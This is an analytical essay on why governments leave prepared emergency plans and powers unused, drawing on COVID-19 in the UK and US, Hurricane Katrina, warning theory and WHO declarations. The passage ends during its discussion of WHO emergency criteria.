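# Why prepared crisis responses go unused: unclear triggers and political reluctance

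## What counts as a prepared response that went unused

Governments, companies and international bodies prepare for emergencies by writing plans, passing laws that take effect only when a minister invokes them, stocking warehouses and setting money aside. When an emergency comes, they often use these preparations late, only in part, or not at all. This has happened in epidemics, famines and banking crises. The problem is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because several AI developers have promised to tighten their safeguards if their models reach a stated level of dangerous capability.

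Four common explanations for why prepared responses go unused are that the warning signs are ambiguous, that the rule for using the response is unclear, that whoever acts first suffers visible political damage, and that many crises build so gradually that no single day looks like the day to act. Judging between these explanations requires clear terms, because "they had a plan and didn't use it" can describe quite different events.

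### From signal to execution

A *prepared response* is a plan, standby power or standby capacity set up before a crisis for use in it. A plan sets out in writing who should do what. A standby power is a legal authority that has no effect until an official invokes it. Standby capacity means people, funds and stockpiles on call. For example, the British armed forces put a COVID Support Force on standby in March 2020. *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (Moosavian, Walker and Blick, 2021) reports that 2,342 of its personnel were helping civil authorities by mid-November.

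*Activation* is the decision to put a prepared response into effect, and the *trigger* is the condition under which that is supposed to happen. A trigger can be a number, such as a weekly case count, or a phrase that calls for judgement, such as "the need is urgent". An automatic trigger needs no further decision once someone confirms that the condition holds. Under *discretion*, an official decides at the time whether to activate the response.

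Five links connect the first sign of trouble to help on the ground, and a response can fail at any of them.

| Link | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Evidence of a possible crisis reaches the organisation | Nobody collects it, or it fits a false alarm just as well |
| Assessment | Someone judges what the evidence means and compares it with the trigger | Experts disagree, or their judgement stops at a desk with no power to act |
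| Authority | A person or body has the right to decide, and knows it | Two offices each wait for the other, or lawyers doubt that the power applies |
| Activation | That person or body, or an automatic rule, puts the response into effect | The decision-maker waits, declines or picks another course |
| Execution | Staff, money and supplies do what the plan promised | Stock has expired, staff lack training, or the scheme reaches few people |

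These failures look alike from the outside because the supplies are still in the warehouse, but they need very different remedies. Better disease surveillance does not help if a minister already has the data and fears bad press. If the masks perished years ago, even a minister willing to act has no usable ones to distribute.

The last link, carrying out a response once it has been activated, is easy to overlook because activation makes the news. In 2020 the UK's Ministry of Justice announced that it would release suitable prisoners shortly before the end of their sentences, to ease conditions in jails during the pandemic. Officials estimated that up to 4,000 people would qualify. Moosavian and colleagues report that 209 had left prison by 3 July. The ministry devised the scheme during the crisis, so it was not a prepared response, but it shows that a measure can be announced and then go largely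 unimplemented.

### Four outcomes and their lookalikes

An authority may never activate a prepared response, or it may activate it late, activate only part of it, or improvise something else instead. These can overlap, as when an authority improvises for a month and then activates the plan late.

The UK's handling of COVID-19 gives examples of both late and improvised responses. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, the statutory UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the criticism that the country's four governments were wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March 2020, but found that their earlier failure to act promptly and effectively had put them in that position. The government also improvised new committees. The UK normally runs emergencies through a committee called COBR, but on 17 March 2020 the government announced a separate daily coronavirus meeting and four new ministerial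 groups. By June, two further committees had apparently replaced those groups. In *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020), the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee could not establish what role COBR still had.

Several other situations resemble non-use but need different treatment. An authority may have had no plan, in which case the failure lies in preparation. It may have had a bad plan. NHS Providers (2024), the association of English health service trusts, summarised the Inquiry's earlier findings that UK preparedness policy documents were out of date, full of jargon, and tied to procedures that could cause long delays. Ignoring such documents may be better for the public than following them. An authority may also have a sound plan but lack the means to carry it out. The same summary mentions a lack of attention to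 the systems for testing, tracing and isolating the infected, which ministers could not have set up in a week.

Justified restraint is the hardest case to distinguish from a failure to use a prepared response. If officials check the evidence against the trigger and find that the condition is not met, they have followed the plan by doing nothing. Similarly, a power may go unused because nobody needs it. Professor King told the UK Parliament that ministers never used some of the powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020, the emergency statute passed that March. That alone does not show that anything went wrong, because legislators in a hurry tend to ask for more than they need.

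### Why the record is skewed

Most knowledge of unused responses comes from inquiries held after disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health ministry receives 100 warnings of similar strength over several decades, and five of them precede a real epidemic. If the ministry ignores all 100, the country holds five inquiries into ignored warnings, while the other 95 warnings leave hardly any records. Someone who read the five reports would think such warnings reliable, even though each had a one-in-twenty chance of being right when it was issued.

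Plans that work without attracting attention are also missing from the record. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, an expert panel that the government convenes in a crisis, advised on the 2009 swine flu pandemic and, by the count of Moosavian and colleagues, met for seven more emergencies before COVID-19. None of them led to anything like the ten-module public inquiry that followed COVID-19, so the record probably overstates how often prepared responses fail. But it also leaves out authorities that ignored their own plans and got lucky, which has the opposite effect, so we can't calculate a failure rate from inquiry reports.

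Hindsight adds a second distortion. Once people know how events turned out, the signs that pointed to that outcome seem clearer than they did at the time. Inquiries make this worse because part of an investigator's job is to search the archive for the memo that proved correct. That memo is then read separately from the ones that proved wrong, although the official first read it among them.

A claim that an authority should have used a prepared response is fair only if it accounts for what the authority knew or could readily have found out on the day, what the plan or statute required on that evidence, and the downsides of activation, including those if the alarm had proved false. If the decision stayed open for weeks, the assessment has to be repeated for each date on which someone could have decided differently, because the answer can change.

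### A hard case: the Civil Contingencies Act

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a useful test case because it at first looks like a clear example of a prepared response that went unused. Parliament passed it after fuel protests, floods and foot-and-mouth disease had exposed weaknesses in the older law. Part 1 requires local bodies to assess risks and make plans. Part 2 gives ministers a broad standby power to make emergency regulations, which can even amend Acts of Parliament. The Act's official notes give an epidemic as an example of an event that could qualify. No government used Part 2 before 2020 or during the pandemic.

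Ministers can make emergency regulations only if three conditions, which they call the "triple lock", are met: an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; the regulations are necessary to deal with it; and the need is urgent. Under section 21(5), ministers may not use the Act where existing legislation would deal with the emergency without a risk of serious delay. Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any event, though ministers can make them again.

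The government took two other routes. It wrote the Coronavirus Bill, which Parliament passed in three sitting days and which became law on 25 March 2020. The new Act contained no lockdown power of its own, and the government then imposed the lockdown with regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, whose powers Parliament had widened in 2008 after the SARS outbreak.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) records that on 2 March COBR concluded it could not use the 2004 Act in place of a new bill because "there is still time to legislate". Officials had advised that the peak of the epidemic was probably eight weeks off, which left time to pass a bill, and had doubted that the Act's urgency condition was met. On the evidence of that day, this was a reasonable view. Three weeks later the country was in lockdown, the bill was being rushed through Parliament,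 and there was no longer ample time. But by then COBR had also received advice, on 20 March, to rely on another existing law, the 1984 Act.

It is much more doubtful that the statute ruled out its own use. Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, told MPs that the powers were meant for an "unexpected bolt from the blue" and not for a developing threat. Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the problem had been known too early to qualify as an emergency, although he had privately favoured using the Act, according to the briefing for the 2 March meeting. Moosavian and colleagues answer that the Act contains no rule against foreseeable crises, and that Part 1 would make little sense if it did, since nobody can plan for an unforeseeable crisis. Legal experts who gave evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee also rejected the government's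 reading. The committee pointed out that the third lock refers to existing legislation and does not mention laws that Parliament might still pass. It concluded that the decision not to use the Act looked like a political preference.

Section 21(5) gives the government a better argument. In *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021), the House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted that the section was a practical limitation, because there will nearly always be some doubt about how fast an alternative law could work. Moosavian and colleagues reply that no minister had claimed that the section prevented use of the Act. This is odd, since they also quote Boris Johnson, then prime minister, telling the Commons in November 2020 that one of the tests was that no powers already existed elsewhere, and that the 1984 Act supplied them.

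Using the Act also had legal drawbacks. A court could strike down emergency regulations but not an Act of Parliament, and renewing every measure each month would have been a burden. The first ministers of Scotland and Wales, Nicola Sturgeon and Mark Drakeford, preferred public health powers that let each nation respond to its own outbreak. Officials also warned, in briefings published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the first use of the Act might look like "an overreaction or failure to prepare" and would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip". These concerns about appearances had no bearing on whether the legal conditions were met.

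The chosen route also had a smaller legal advantage than promised, because ministers still imposed the lockdown by regulation and people challenged it in court. Parliament also scrutinised the lockdown less. The first regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May, 39 days later. Under the 2004 Act, they would have lapsed after seven days without a vote, and the Speakers would have had to recall Parliament from recess to hold one. The Commons committee thought ministers could have used the Act as a "stop-gap" while Parliament examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. The Lords committee did not think the Act would have solved every problem, but agreed that even temporary use could have improved oversight.

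The Inquiry declined to say which Act would have been better. There is only a weak case that leaving the 2004 Act unused was a failure to respond to the pandemic. Ministers used another prepared response, their existing legal power to order a lockdown, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the 2004 Act would have made them order one sooner. The case that it was a failure of accountability is much stronger. The episode is also good evidence of how a power goes unused, because ministers, parliamentary committees and academic lawyers could not agree whether the Act's conditions were met, and officials worried about how a first use would look.

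Whether the Act counts as an unused response depends on whether one considers Part 2 alone or the Act as a whole. Part 2 went unused, but local bodies did coordinate the response in their areas under Part 1. Moosavian and colleagues treat the disuse of Part 2 before 2020 as a sign that Part 1 and the safeguards were working. The UK Government (2026) has since agreed to examine how Part 2 could apply to pandemics, and whether its safeguards need adjusting, as part of a review due before Parliament by March 2027.

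## The 2016 US pandemic playbook and the first weeks of COVID-19

In 2016 US civil servants compiled the *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* for the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. The 69-page guide to managing outbreaks of dangerous new diseases was marked "Not for Public Distribution". Axios' *Road not taken* recounts that the civil servants wanted the government to handle the next epidemic better than it had handled Ebola in 2014 and 2015, and that the Trump administration was briefed on the playbook in 2017. In March 2020, as hospitals scrambled for masks, the news outlet Politico released the document and reported that the administration had not followed it.

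The playbook has become a standard example of a plan that a government had and did not use. Whether it is a good example depends on what guidance officials would have found in it in January 2020.

### How the playbook works

The playbook is a decision aid for officials who coordinate between departments. For each stage of an outbreak, it lists questions to ask, the agencies that can answer them, and decisions to take to the NSC's committees. These committees rise from specialist working groups through deputies and cabinet members to the president. Half of the playbook covers outbreaks still abroad, and the other half covers disease inside the United States.

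Each half starts from a dashboard, a one-page table for rating the outbreak. Officials consider how the disease is spreading, what harm it is doing to public health and development, whether it threatens political stability, and how likely it is to reach or alarm the United States. The ratings place the outbreak in a phase, from normal operations through "elevated threat" and "credible threat" to several phases of active response.

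Under the playbook's domestic pages on a credible threat, which are typical, officials should find out how fast the disease is spreading, how confident they are in case detection, and whether diagnostic capacity is keeping up. Most of these questions go to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and its public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Officials then work through a list of decisions, such as whether to restrict travel or declare a public health emergency, and where the money will come from.

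The playbook's guidance on protective equipment is brief. According to an appendix, officials should check whether health workers have enough of it. If they do, officials should work out what would signal that supplies are running out, and if not, consider releasing equipment from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. Buying more is one item in a list of tasks for protecting workers.

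The playbook is firmer about funding, recommending an early analysis of what different scenarios would cost and "an early decision to request supplemental funding from Congress, if needed". It has only one line on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of a manufacturer's other customers. That line mentions prioritising and allocating resources but doesn't indicate which goods might need it.

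The playbook applied to the disease that arrived in 2020. It listed SARS and other novel coronaviruses among the pathogens that would cause heightened concern, so officials had no reason to set it aside as a plan for influenza only.

### Whether anything in it compels action

The playbook was meant to provide "specific triggers for response actions", and its domestic dashboard does contain triggers. One human case of a pathogen with pandemic potential, anywhere in the world, moves the United States from normal operations to an elevated threat. Several confirmed cases raise the level to a credible threat. Efficient and sustained spread between people, or a declared public health emergency, starts the response phases. Later phases follow when US cases climb or when the burden on hospitals exceeds a state's resources.

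However, these triggers only change the phase, which brings new questions and new decisions. No trigger in the playbook requires officials to buy supplies, close schools or distribute masks. The closest thing to a compulsory step is that, if a threat emerges quickly, officials are to use a notification protocol to convene all the relevant departments. Everything else is left to their discretion. The playbook also seems inconsistent about how much authority its dashboards carry. It calls them "guidance for discussion" on one page, and on the next it says that the tables "govern United States decision-making".

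Some of the triggers are also circular. Declaring a public health emergency is one of the events that opens the response phases, but the health secretary makes that declaration, so a secretary who hesitates can delay the phase that is supposed to prompt action. Sustained spread between people is an alternative trigger that avoids this problem, although someone still has to judge when spread is sustained. Elsewhere the playbook leaves the triggers for officials to write during the crisis. If officials decide against declaring an emergency, they should "identify the triggers and thresholds for activating" one later.

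The lack of clear triggers matters most for social distancing. An appendix to the playbook lists home isolation, school closures, telework and the cancellation of large gatherings, and notes that such measures may be the only ones possible when no drug or vaccine is available. It doesn't specify how many cases, deaths or occupied hospital beds should lead a government to adopt any of them.

One of the playbook's own worked examples shows how little the dashboard might have helped at the start of an outbreak. The example applies it to West Africa in March 2014, when the Ebola outbreak that inspired the tool had just begun. Based on an honest reconstruction of what people believed at the time, the overall result was "Monitor", meaning watch and wait, because earlier Ebola outbreaks in Africa had ended after an initial spread and experts were already in the field.

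### The first eleven weeks

The most complete chronology of the federal response is the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022), which draws on more than 90 interviews and briefings and over 70,000 pages of documents. Senate Democrats wrote it about a Republican administration, as CBS News' *Senate report spotlights systemic problems behind early COVID response missteps* notes. It has a political slant, so its dates and quantities are more useful than its judgments.

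The table compares the main steps with what the playbook offered. The assessments in the last column are based on what officials knew at the time.

| Step | What the playbook offered | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the outbreak | Routine monitoring by agencies | CDC learned of it from a public report on 30 December 2019 | On time, given what China had disclosed |
| Travel limits | A decision to consider once the threat is credible | The government restricted travel from China on 31 January | On time, but the virus was already in the country |
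| Public health emergency | A decision to consider once the threat is credible | The health secretary declared one on 31 January | On time |
| Testing | A question about whether diagnostic capacity is keeping up | CDC's test kits failed, and by 29 February it had tested fewer than 1,200 people | Late by at least three weeks |
| Emergency funding | Advice to decide early on a request to Congress | The White House sent its request on 24 February | Late |
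| Protective equipment | Questions about supplies and the stockpile | The government signed its first large contracts on 21 March | Late |
| Nationwide emergency | A description of the president's powers | The president declared one on 13 March | Late for states that needed aid, though the playbook set no date |
| Distancing advice | A list of measures with no threshold | The first nationwide effort began on 16 March | Late, though the playbook set no date |
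| Public information | Advice to use a single federal spokesperson early | CDC gave no briefings from 10 March to 11 June | Missing from the agency with the expertise |

US officials had several warnings in early 2020. During January, news reports described the rapid construction of a 1,000-bed hospital in Wuhan and the lockdown of whole cities. Late that month, Chinese scientists told the Deputy National Security Advisor that the virus was spreading out of control and that about half of cases involved spread without symptoms. He also heard that the outbreak should be compared with the influenza of 1918 rather than SARS in 2003. The president learned of this immediately. On 9 February, a senior health official at the Department of Veterans Affairs warned colleagues that the disease was deadlier and more transmissible than the 2009 swine flu, and that the United States was only a "couple of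 weeks" behind China. The first nationwide distancing effort began 36 days later.

Other parts of the government were much less alarmed. The Department of Homeland Security rated the immediate risk as low until 28 February, and a military health surveillance branch did not raise its threat level until mid-March. If the president had asked his agencies for their views in mid-February, he would have received differing assessments. Under the playbook, however, the response phases applied from 31 January at the latest, because the declaration of a public health emergency was one of their triggers.

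Unlike the other steps, testing failed after it had been activated. CDC recognised early that the country needed a test and developed one, but the kits it sent out were faulty, and the agency took weeks to identify the problem. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, CDC staff still disagree about the cause. Until 27 February, CDC also limited testing mainly to people who had travelled to China or met a confirmed patient, although data from early February showed that most cases outside China involved no travel to the mainland. Commercial laboratories, which performed over 80 percent of the country's tests by April, had little part in testing until March.

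This failure then weakened the information that every other decision depended on. By the end of February, tens of thousands of Americans had probably caught the virus, while officials told the public that there was no community spread. They had tested too few people to detect it. Blood donations from nine states later showed that the virus had been circulating in the country since mid-December.

The playbook's questions would have been most useful for protective equipment. An official who asked in early February whether health workers had enough would have found evidence of shortages in the government's files. A State Department memo of 7 February reported that a large manufacturer could produce only a tenth of its gown inventory because its fabric came from Wuhan. A Homeland Security report the next day noted that 96 percent of pharmacy owners and managers were short of surgical masks. Yet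 in mid-February HHS concluded that there were "no known immediate problems with medical supply chains". The contracts of 21 March covered 598 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter fine particles. Less than 2 percent had arrived by the end of May.

Axios reported that, under the playbook's recommendations, the government should have started gathering equipment at least two months before late March. That is a sensible reading of the playbook's purpose, but the text only calls for officials to ask about supplies and then decide what to do.

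The departure from the playbook is clearer on funding, because the playbook gave actual advice about it. HHS had two emergency funds in January 2020, and both were nearly empty. One had received no new money since 1999. Alex Azar, the health secretary, said he told the White House budget office in early February that the response would need a large supplement. The request went to Congress about three weeks later, with a statement that no agency had yet lacked resources, but many officials told Senate investigators that the shortage had held them back.

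### Why officials did not use it

Politico's reporting supports the simplest account, that the administration had the playbook and ignored it. However, "ignored" suggests that somebody considered the playbook during the outbreak and put it aside, and the published accounts do not document this. The 2017 briefing shows that top officials knew about the playbook then, but it is weaker evidence of what the administration knew in 2020, because many of those who attended might have left.

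The administration replied that the plan was out of date. An NSC official told Politico that later biodefence policies had "superseded" it and that the government was carrying out a more detailed plan. This reply has some merit. The playbook was designed to complement two other federal plans, and both appeared in newer versions after 2016, so an official looking for the latest plan would not have chosen the playbook. One of the two is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2020), which dates from January 2017 and which the agency later posted online. The other is a crisis action plan for pandemics, whose second version dates from January 2018.

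The government did not follow the newer plans either, which weakens this defence. Those plans made HHS the lead department, and the administration's own COVID-19 plan of mid-March confirmed this. On 18 March the president nevertheless told the head of FEMA to take over the next day. One FEMA official described a "surreal experience reorganizing the government in two hours". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee concluded that federal pandemic planning had never allowed for FEMA in charge. That is slightly too strong, since a footnote in the same report quotes the 2017 annex as saying that FEMA "may be called upon to lead" in complex incidents. But that line only permits a change of leader and is not a plan for one, and officials who took part remembered confusion. FEMA's takeover was the third change of leadership in under two months, after HHS took over from the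 NSC in late January and the vice president took over from HHS on 26 February.

Many critics have attributed the playbook's disuse to staff departures. The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'* recounts that Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser, was enthusiastic about the playbook in 2017. In 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, removed Bossert and disbanded the NSC directorate that kept the document. Tracy (2020), in *How Trump Gutted Obama's Pandemic-Preparedness Systems*, reports that former officials blamed this kind of reshuffling, among other things, for leaving the country unprepared. Such changes could plausibly cause a plan to fall out of use, because nobody remains responsible for bringing it to meetings.

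The NSC still warned about the coronavirus after losing the directorate. Outside the Beltway's *NSC Sounded Coronavirus Alarm But Was Ignored*, a blog post that quotes the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin, argues that the remaining team urged the White House very early to take urgent action. The Deputy National Security Advisor's report to the president in late January supports this account. If the reorganisation did harm, it was probably after the warning, when somebody had to press departments for answers about masks and tests. The Week left open whether the 2018 changes explained the failure to follow the playbook.

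The most damaging criticism of the playbook came three years later from the Covid Crisis Group, which had no wish to excuse the administration. CIDRAP's *High-level group distills failures, successes of US COVID response* describes the group as a team of 34 experts who prepared the ground for a national commission that was never created. Its leader, Philip Zelikow, had directed the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the COVID War* (2023) quotes a passage from the group's book, which says that the playbook "did not actually diagram any plays". It set out what officials had to decide but not how to carry out the decision. The experts called it "a blank page" on the job of containing a pandemic on its way to the United States.

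The playbook's text largely supports its critics. It includes a question about diagnostic capacity but no method for bringing in private laboratories to expand testing, and school closures appear only as an item on a list. Still, calling it "a blank page" is an exaggeration. It prompts officials to check supplies, which the federal government was not doing properly at the time. Good checklists often work by making sure that somebody asks an obvious question on time. The playbook also contains sound advice about early funding, so its lack of detail is a poor explanation for the three-week delay over money, though it explains the absence of a distancing plan well.

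The evidence favours a combination of these accounts. No office was responsible for the playbook any longer and newer documents had overtaken it, so few people had reason to open it. Consulting it would have improved some decisions in February, most likely those on supplies and funding, but the playbook could not have forced any of them.

### What Crimson Contagion had already shown

Even a better plan would have been limited by a lack of resources. In 2019 HHS ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which government agencies rehearsed their response to an imagined influenza pandemic. Its after-action report appeared in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. HHS found that the country "lacks domestic manufacturing capacity" to produce enough protective equipment, needles and syringes.

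By then it was too late to build factories, but a 2017 memo to a senior White House budget official had already identified a likely shortage of protective equipment and "an alarming shortage of vaccines and even syringes". CDC had earlier estimated that health workers would need between 1.7 and 3.5 billion respirators in a pandemic. In January 2020 the stockpile held 12.5 million, less than 1 percent of even the lower estimate, and many were past their expiry date. The government had never replaced the equipment it handed out during the 2009 swine flu pandemic because it lacked the money.

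Releasing the whole stockpile in early February would have put masks in hospitals sooner, but it would not have made them last. The stockpile had distributed its entire supply for the states by 19 April. It divided the supply by population, so New Jersey received less than 5 percent of the respirators it requested in March, while North Dakota received more than 73,000 without requesting any. The playbook's question about whether to release equipment would not have prevented this, because it did not address how to divide a supply that was far too small.

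CDC directors under presidents of both parties have accepted that the weakness went beyond particular decisions. Robert Redfield, who led the agency in 2020, told the Senate investigators that the government "was not set up for a national response to a respiratory pandemic". His successor, Rochelle Walensky, said in 2022 that CDC's performance "did not reliably meet expectations", a remark that the conservative Heritage Foundation (2023) used in its case for reform. The Covid Crisis Group's *Lessons from the COVID War* similarly concluded that the country's scientific knowledge far exceeded its organised ability to apply it.

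### Whether earlier action would have saved lives

Short delays do serious harm in an epidemic because infections multiply. If infections doubled every three days, for example, a government that waited one more week would face about five times as many when it acted.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated the effect of earlier distancing in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They fitted a model of transmission within and between US counties to reported cases and deaths and data on people's movements from mid-March to 3 May 2020, and used it to estimate how far transmission fell in each county once distancing began. They then ran the model again with the same fall in transmission one or two weeks earlier. In the one-week scenario, the country avoided roughly half of the deaths reported by 3 May,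 or tens of thousands of deaths.

The direction of this result is almost certainly right, but its size depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The model assumes that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when far fewer had died and the danger was less visible. It combines the effect of government orders with that of people staying at home voluntarily. It also relies on case counts from weeks when the country was testing badly. It counts deaths avoided up to early May, but some of these might only have been delayed if the country had then relaxed distancing. The study is also limited as evidence about the playbook, because the playbook contained no date or threshold for distancing. Officials could have followed it exactly and still acted on 16 March.

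Taiwan faced much the same early signal as the United States and moved faster. On 31 December 2019, its health officials began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan. On 20 January 2020, a day before Taiwan and the United States each confirmed a first case, it activated its Central Epidemic Command Center, a standing arrangement for directing several ministries at once. Taiwan reported fewer than ten COVID-19 deaths in the whole of 2020.

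The comparison with Taiwan shows that a government could reasonably have activated a response on the evidence available in January, but it does not show that early activation caused Taiwan's low death toll. Taiwan is an island, so it could control its borders more easily, and its deadly 2003 SARS outbreak had left it with working institutions and a public used to masks. People also choose Taiwan for this comparison because it did well, and a single success chosen after the fact cannot show how often early activation works.

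The US also declared a public health emergency only 11 days after Taiwan opened its command centre. The two governments differed much more in what they did next. Taiwan restricted mask exports in January and was rationing masks by early February. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that, in those same weeks, the US State Department sent 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to China on repatriation flights.

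## Ambiguous signals and unclear activation rules

In February 2020, US officials lacked the test results to show how far the coronavirus had spread. They also had no threshold for closing schools, and more testing would not have given them one.

An ambiguous signal is evidence that fits both a coming crisis and a false alarm. An unclear activation rule is a trigger whose wording leaves open whether it applies or who decides. People often confuse the two because both lead to meetings that end without a decision. If officials who knew for certain that the crisis was coming would still argue about whether the plan applied, the problem lies in the rule.

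### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter brought the distinction between signal and noise into the study of warning when she explained why Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the United States. A signal is evidence of the coming event, and noise is the competing evidence around it. *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), a profile by RAND, the research organisation where she worked, sums up her theory as a failure to see the signals amid the noise.

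Noise of this kind can be good evidence of something else. Some of the signals Wohlstetter describes in *Pearl Harbor* pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Analysts were reasonable to take those signals seriously, and Japan did advance southward that December. Other information moved slowly through the bureaucracy or was kept secret, and nobody at the centre put it all together. Sharing that information would have helped, but it would also have given everyone more noise to read.

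The book's foreword also warns against "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 fits this description. *A rapid risk analysis tool to prioritise response to infectious disease outbreaks* reports that laboratories and surveillance systems misdiagnosed Ebola as Lassa fever or cholera. Both diseases were familiar in the region, unlike Ebola.

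### How likely a crisis must be

Officials who wait until a signal is unambiguous will usually act too late. The cost-loss rule, which is familiar from weather forecasting, gives a way to decide earlier. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that action would avert if the crisis came, and p the probability of the crisis. Acting costs C whether or not the crisis comes. Failing to act loses L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is therefore the better choice when pL is greater than C, or when

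p > C / L.

If acting costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose that a crisis occurs in 2% of the periods that an agency monitors. Its warning system detects 80% of crises, but also raises an alarm in 10% of the periods without one. Over 1,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
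| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 alarms, 16 (14%) coincide with a crisis. This is well above the 5% threshold, so the agency should act on every alarm, even though 86% of them will be false. Over the 1,000 periods, this policy costs 194 units, with 114 for the activations and 80 for the four missed crises. Never acting would cost 400, and acting in every period would cost 1,000.

An agency that follows the rule can still look incompetent. If the alarms are independent, there is a 47% chance that its first five activations will all be false alarms. A critic who judges the agency by its share of false alarms would conclude that it overreacts, even though it is cutting losses by half.

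The example also shows how a "poverty of expectations", as the foreword to Wohlstetter's book calls it, leads to inaction. If officials believe that crises occur in 0.5% of periods rather than 2%, the same alarm implies a probability of only 3.9%. They would then do nothing, even though they trust the warning system and reason correctly from it. Costs can matter just as much. If acting costs 4 units, the threshold rises to 20% and a 14% chance is no longer enough, so two officials who agree about the evidence can still disagree about what to do.

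An official can also wait for more information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an intelligence analyst who updates the probability of each scenario as signals arrive and must decide whether to alert a decision-maker now or wait. In the example above, suppose the result of a second, independent test of the same accuracy is due next week. If it also raises an alarm, the chance of a crisis rises to 57%. If it does not, the chance falls below 4%, and the agency should hold back. Waiting would be sensible if the delay did no harm, but acting at once is better if a week's delay would reduce the loss that action can prevent by more than about a tenth.

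The rule is an imperfect guide to real crises. Nobody knows the base rate of new pandemics very precisely, and the cost of a lockdown and the deaths it prevents are in different units. Officials who fear personal blame for a false alarm will also demand a higher probability than C/L. Still, the rule is useful because it forces people to say whether they disagree about the probability, the cost or the loss.

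### Hurricane Katrina and the unused annex

Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded New Orleans. It is close to a pure case of an unclear activation rule because the signal was strong. Two days before landfall, the National Weather Service predicted that a hurricane in one of the two strongest categories would strike New Orleans. Scientists had projected for some time that a major hurricane would probably flood the city.

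The federal government's National Response Plan contained a Catastrophic Incident Annex for disasters on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. Federal agencies normally wait for a state to request help, which works badly when the disaster has overwhelmed the state's own officials. Government Executive's *DHS failed to use catastrophe response plan in Katrina's wake* (2005) explains that the annex let the government send medical teams, search and rescue teams, shelters, food and water without a request. Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff declared Katrina an "incident of national significance" on 30 August but never activated the annex.

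One defence of this decision was that the annex was meant for disasters that strike without notice, whereas forecasters had tracked Katrina for days. In *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives Select Committee accepted that the annex might be particularly suited to no-notice events. But it pointed out that, according to the annex, a catastrophic incident *may* occur with little or no warning. That wording does not exclude a forecast disaster.

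Michael Gove made much the same argument when he defended leaving the UK's Civil Contingencies Act unused, saying it was meant for a "bolt from the blue". On both readings, a government can't use an emergency power if it saw the emergency coming. This is strange, because a government can move supplies most easily in the days between a warning and a disaster.

The other defence was that aid was already moving, so the annex might have added little. Agencies had placed supplies near the expected disaster area, Louisiana had said it was satisfied with them, and Michael Brown, the head of FEMA, had ordered that as much as possible be "jammed up" the supply chain. The Select Committee replied that these supplies would have been appropriate for an ordinary disaster but were clearly insufficient for a catastrophe.

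Later events support the committee. Because Chertoff had not designated the disaster as catastrophic, federal officials in the field eventually bypassed the established procedures and provided assistance anyway. Brown told the House committee that the federal government took over on the third day after the storm. "We federalized this operation without federalizing it," he said, in testimony quoted by Government Executive. Officials thus did roughly what the annex would have allowed, but later and without clear authority. The effect of an earlier activation is harder to judge. It could have removed the wait for state requests, but not supplied more trucks or drained the roads.

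It was also unclear who was in charge. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the government had not designated anyone in advance to lead the response, despite clear warnings from the National Hurricane Center. VPM's *Clear and Decisive Leadership* (2006) quotes this finding and the auditors' judgment that governments were too slow to determine that the event was catastrophic. The auditors had recommended a single accountable leader in 1993.

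However, the Coast Guard and the Department of Defense did prepare early for a major disaster, so the unclear rules did not prevent all initiative. Chertoff could defend leaving the annex unused because its wording was unclear, but he could also have adopted the broader reading, which the text supports.

### WHO's emergency declarations

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a formal alarm for epidemics, the *public health emergency of international concern*. It comes from the International Health Regulations, which apply to 196 countries, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). A declaration has limited legal effects. WHO may issue temporary recommendations to governments only after declaring an emergency, according to the American Society of International Law's ASIL Insights (2024). These recommendations cover matters such as border screening,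 and governments may ignore them.

Hemmat et al. (2025) list three criteria for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC): the event is extraordinary, it poses a public health risk to other countries through international spread, and it potentially requires a coordinated international response. According to *PHEIC*, a glossary entry from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, this implies a situation that is "serious, unusual or unexpected". The definition contains no number of cases, deaths or countries, and words such as "extraordinary" and "potentially" can support opposite decisions on the same facts.

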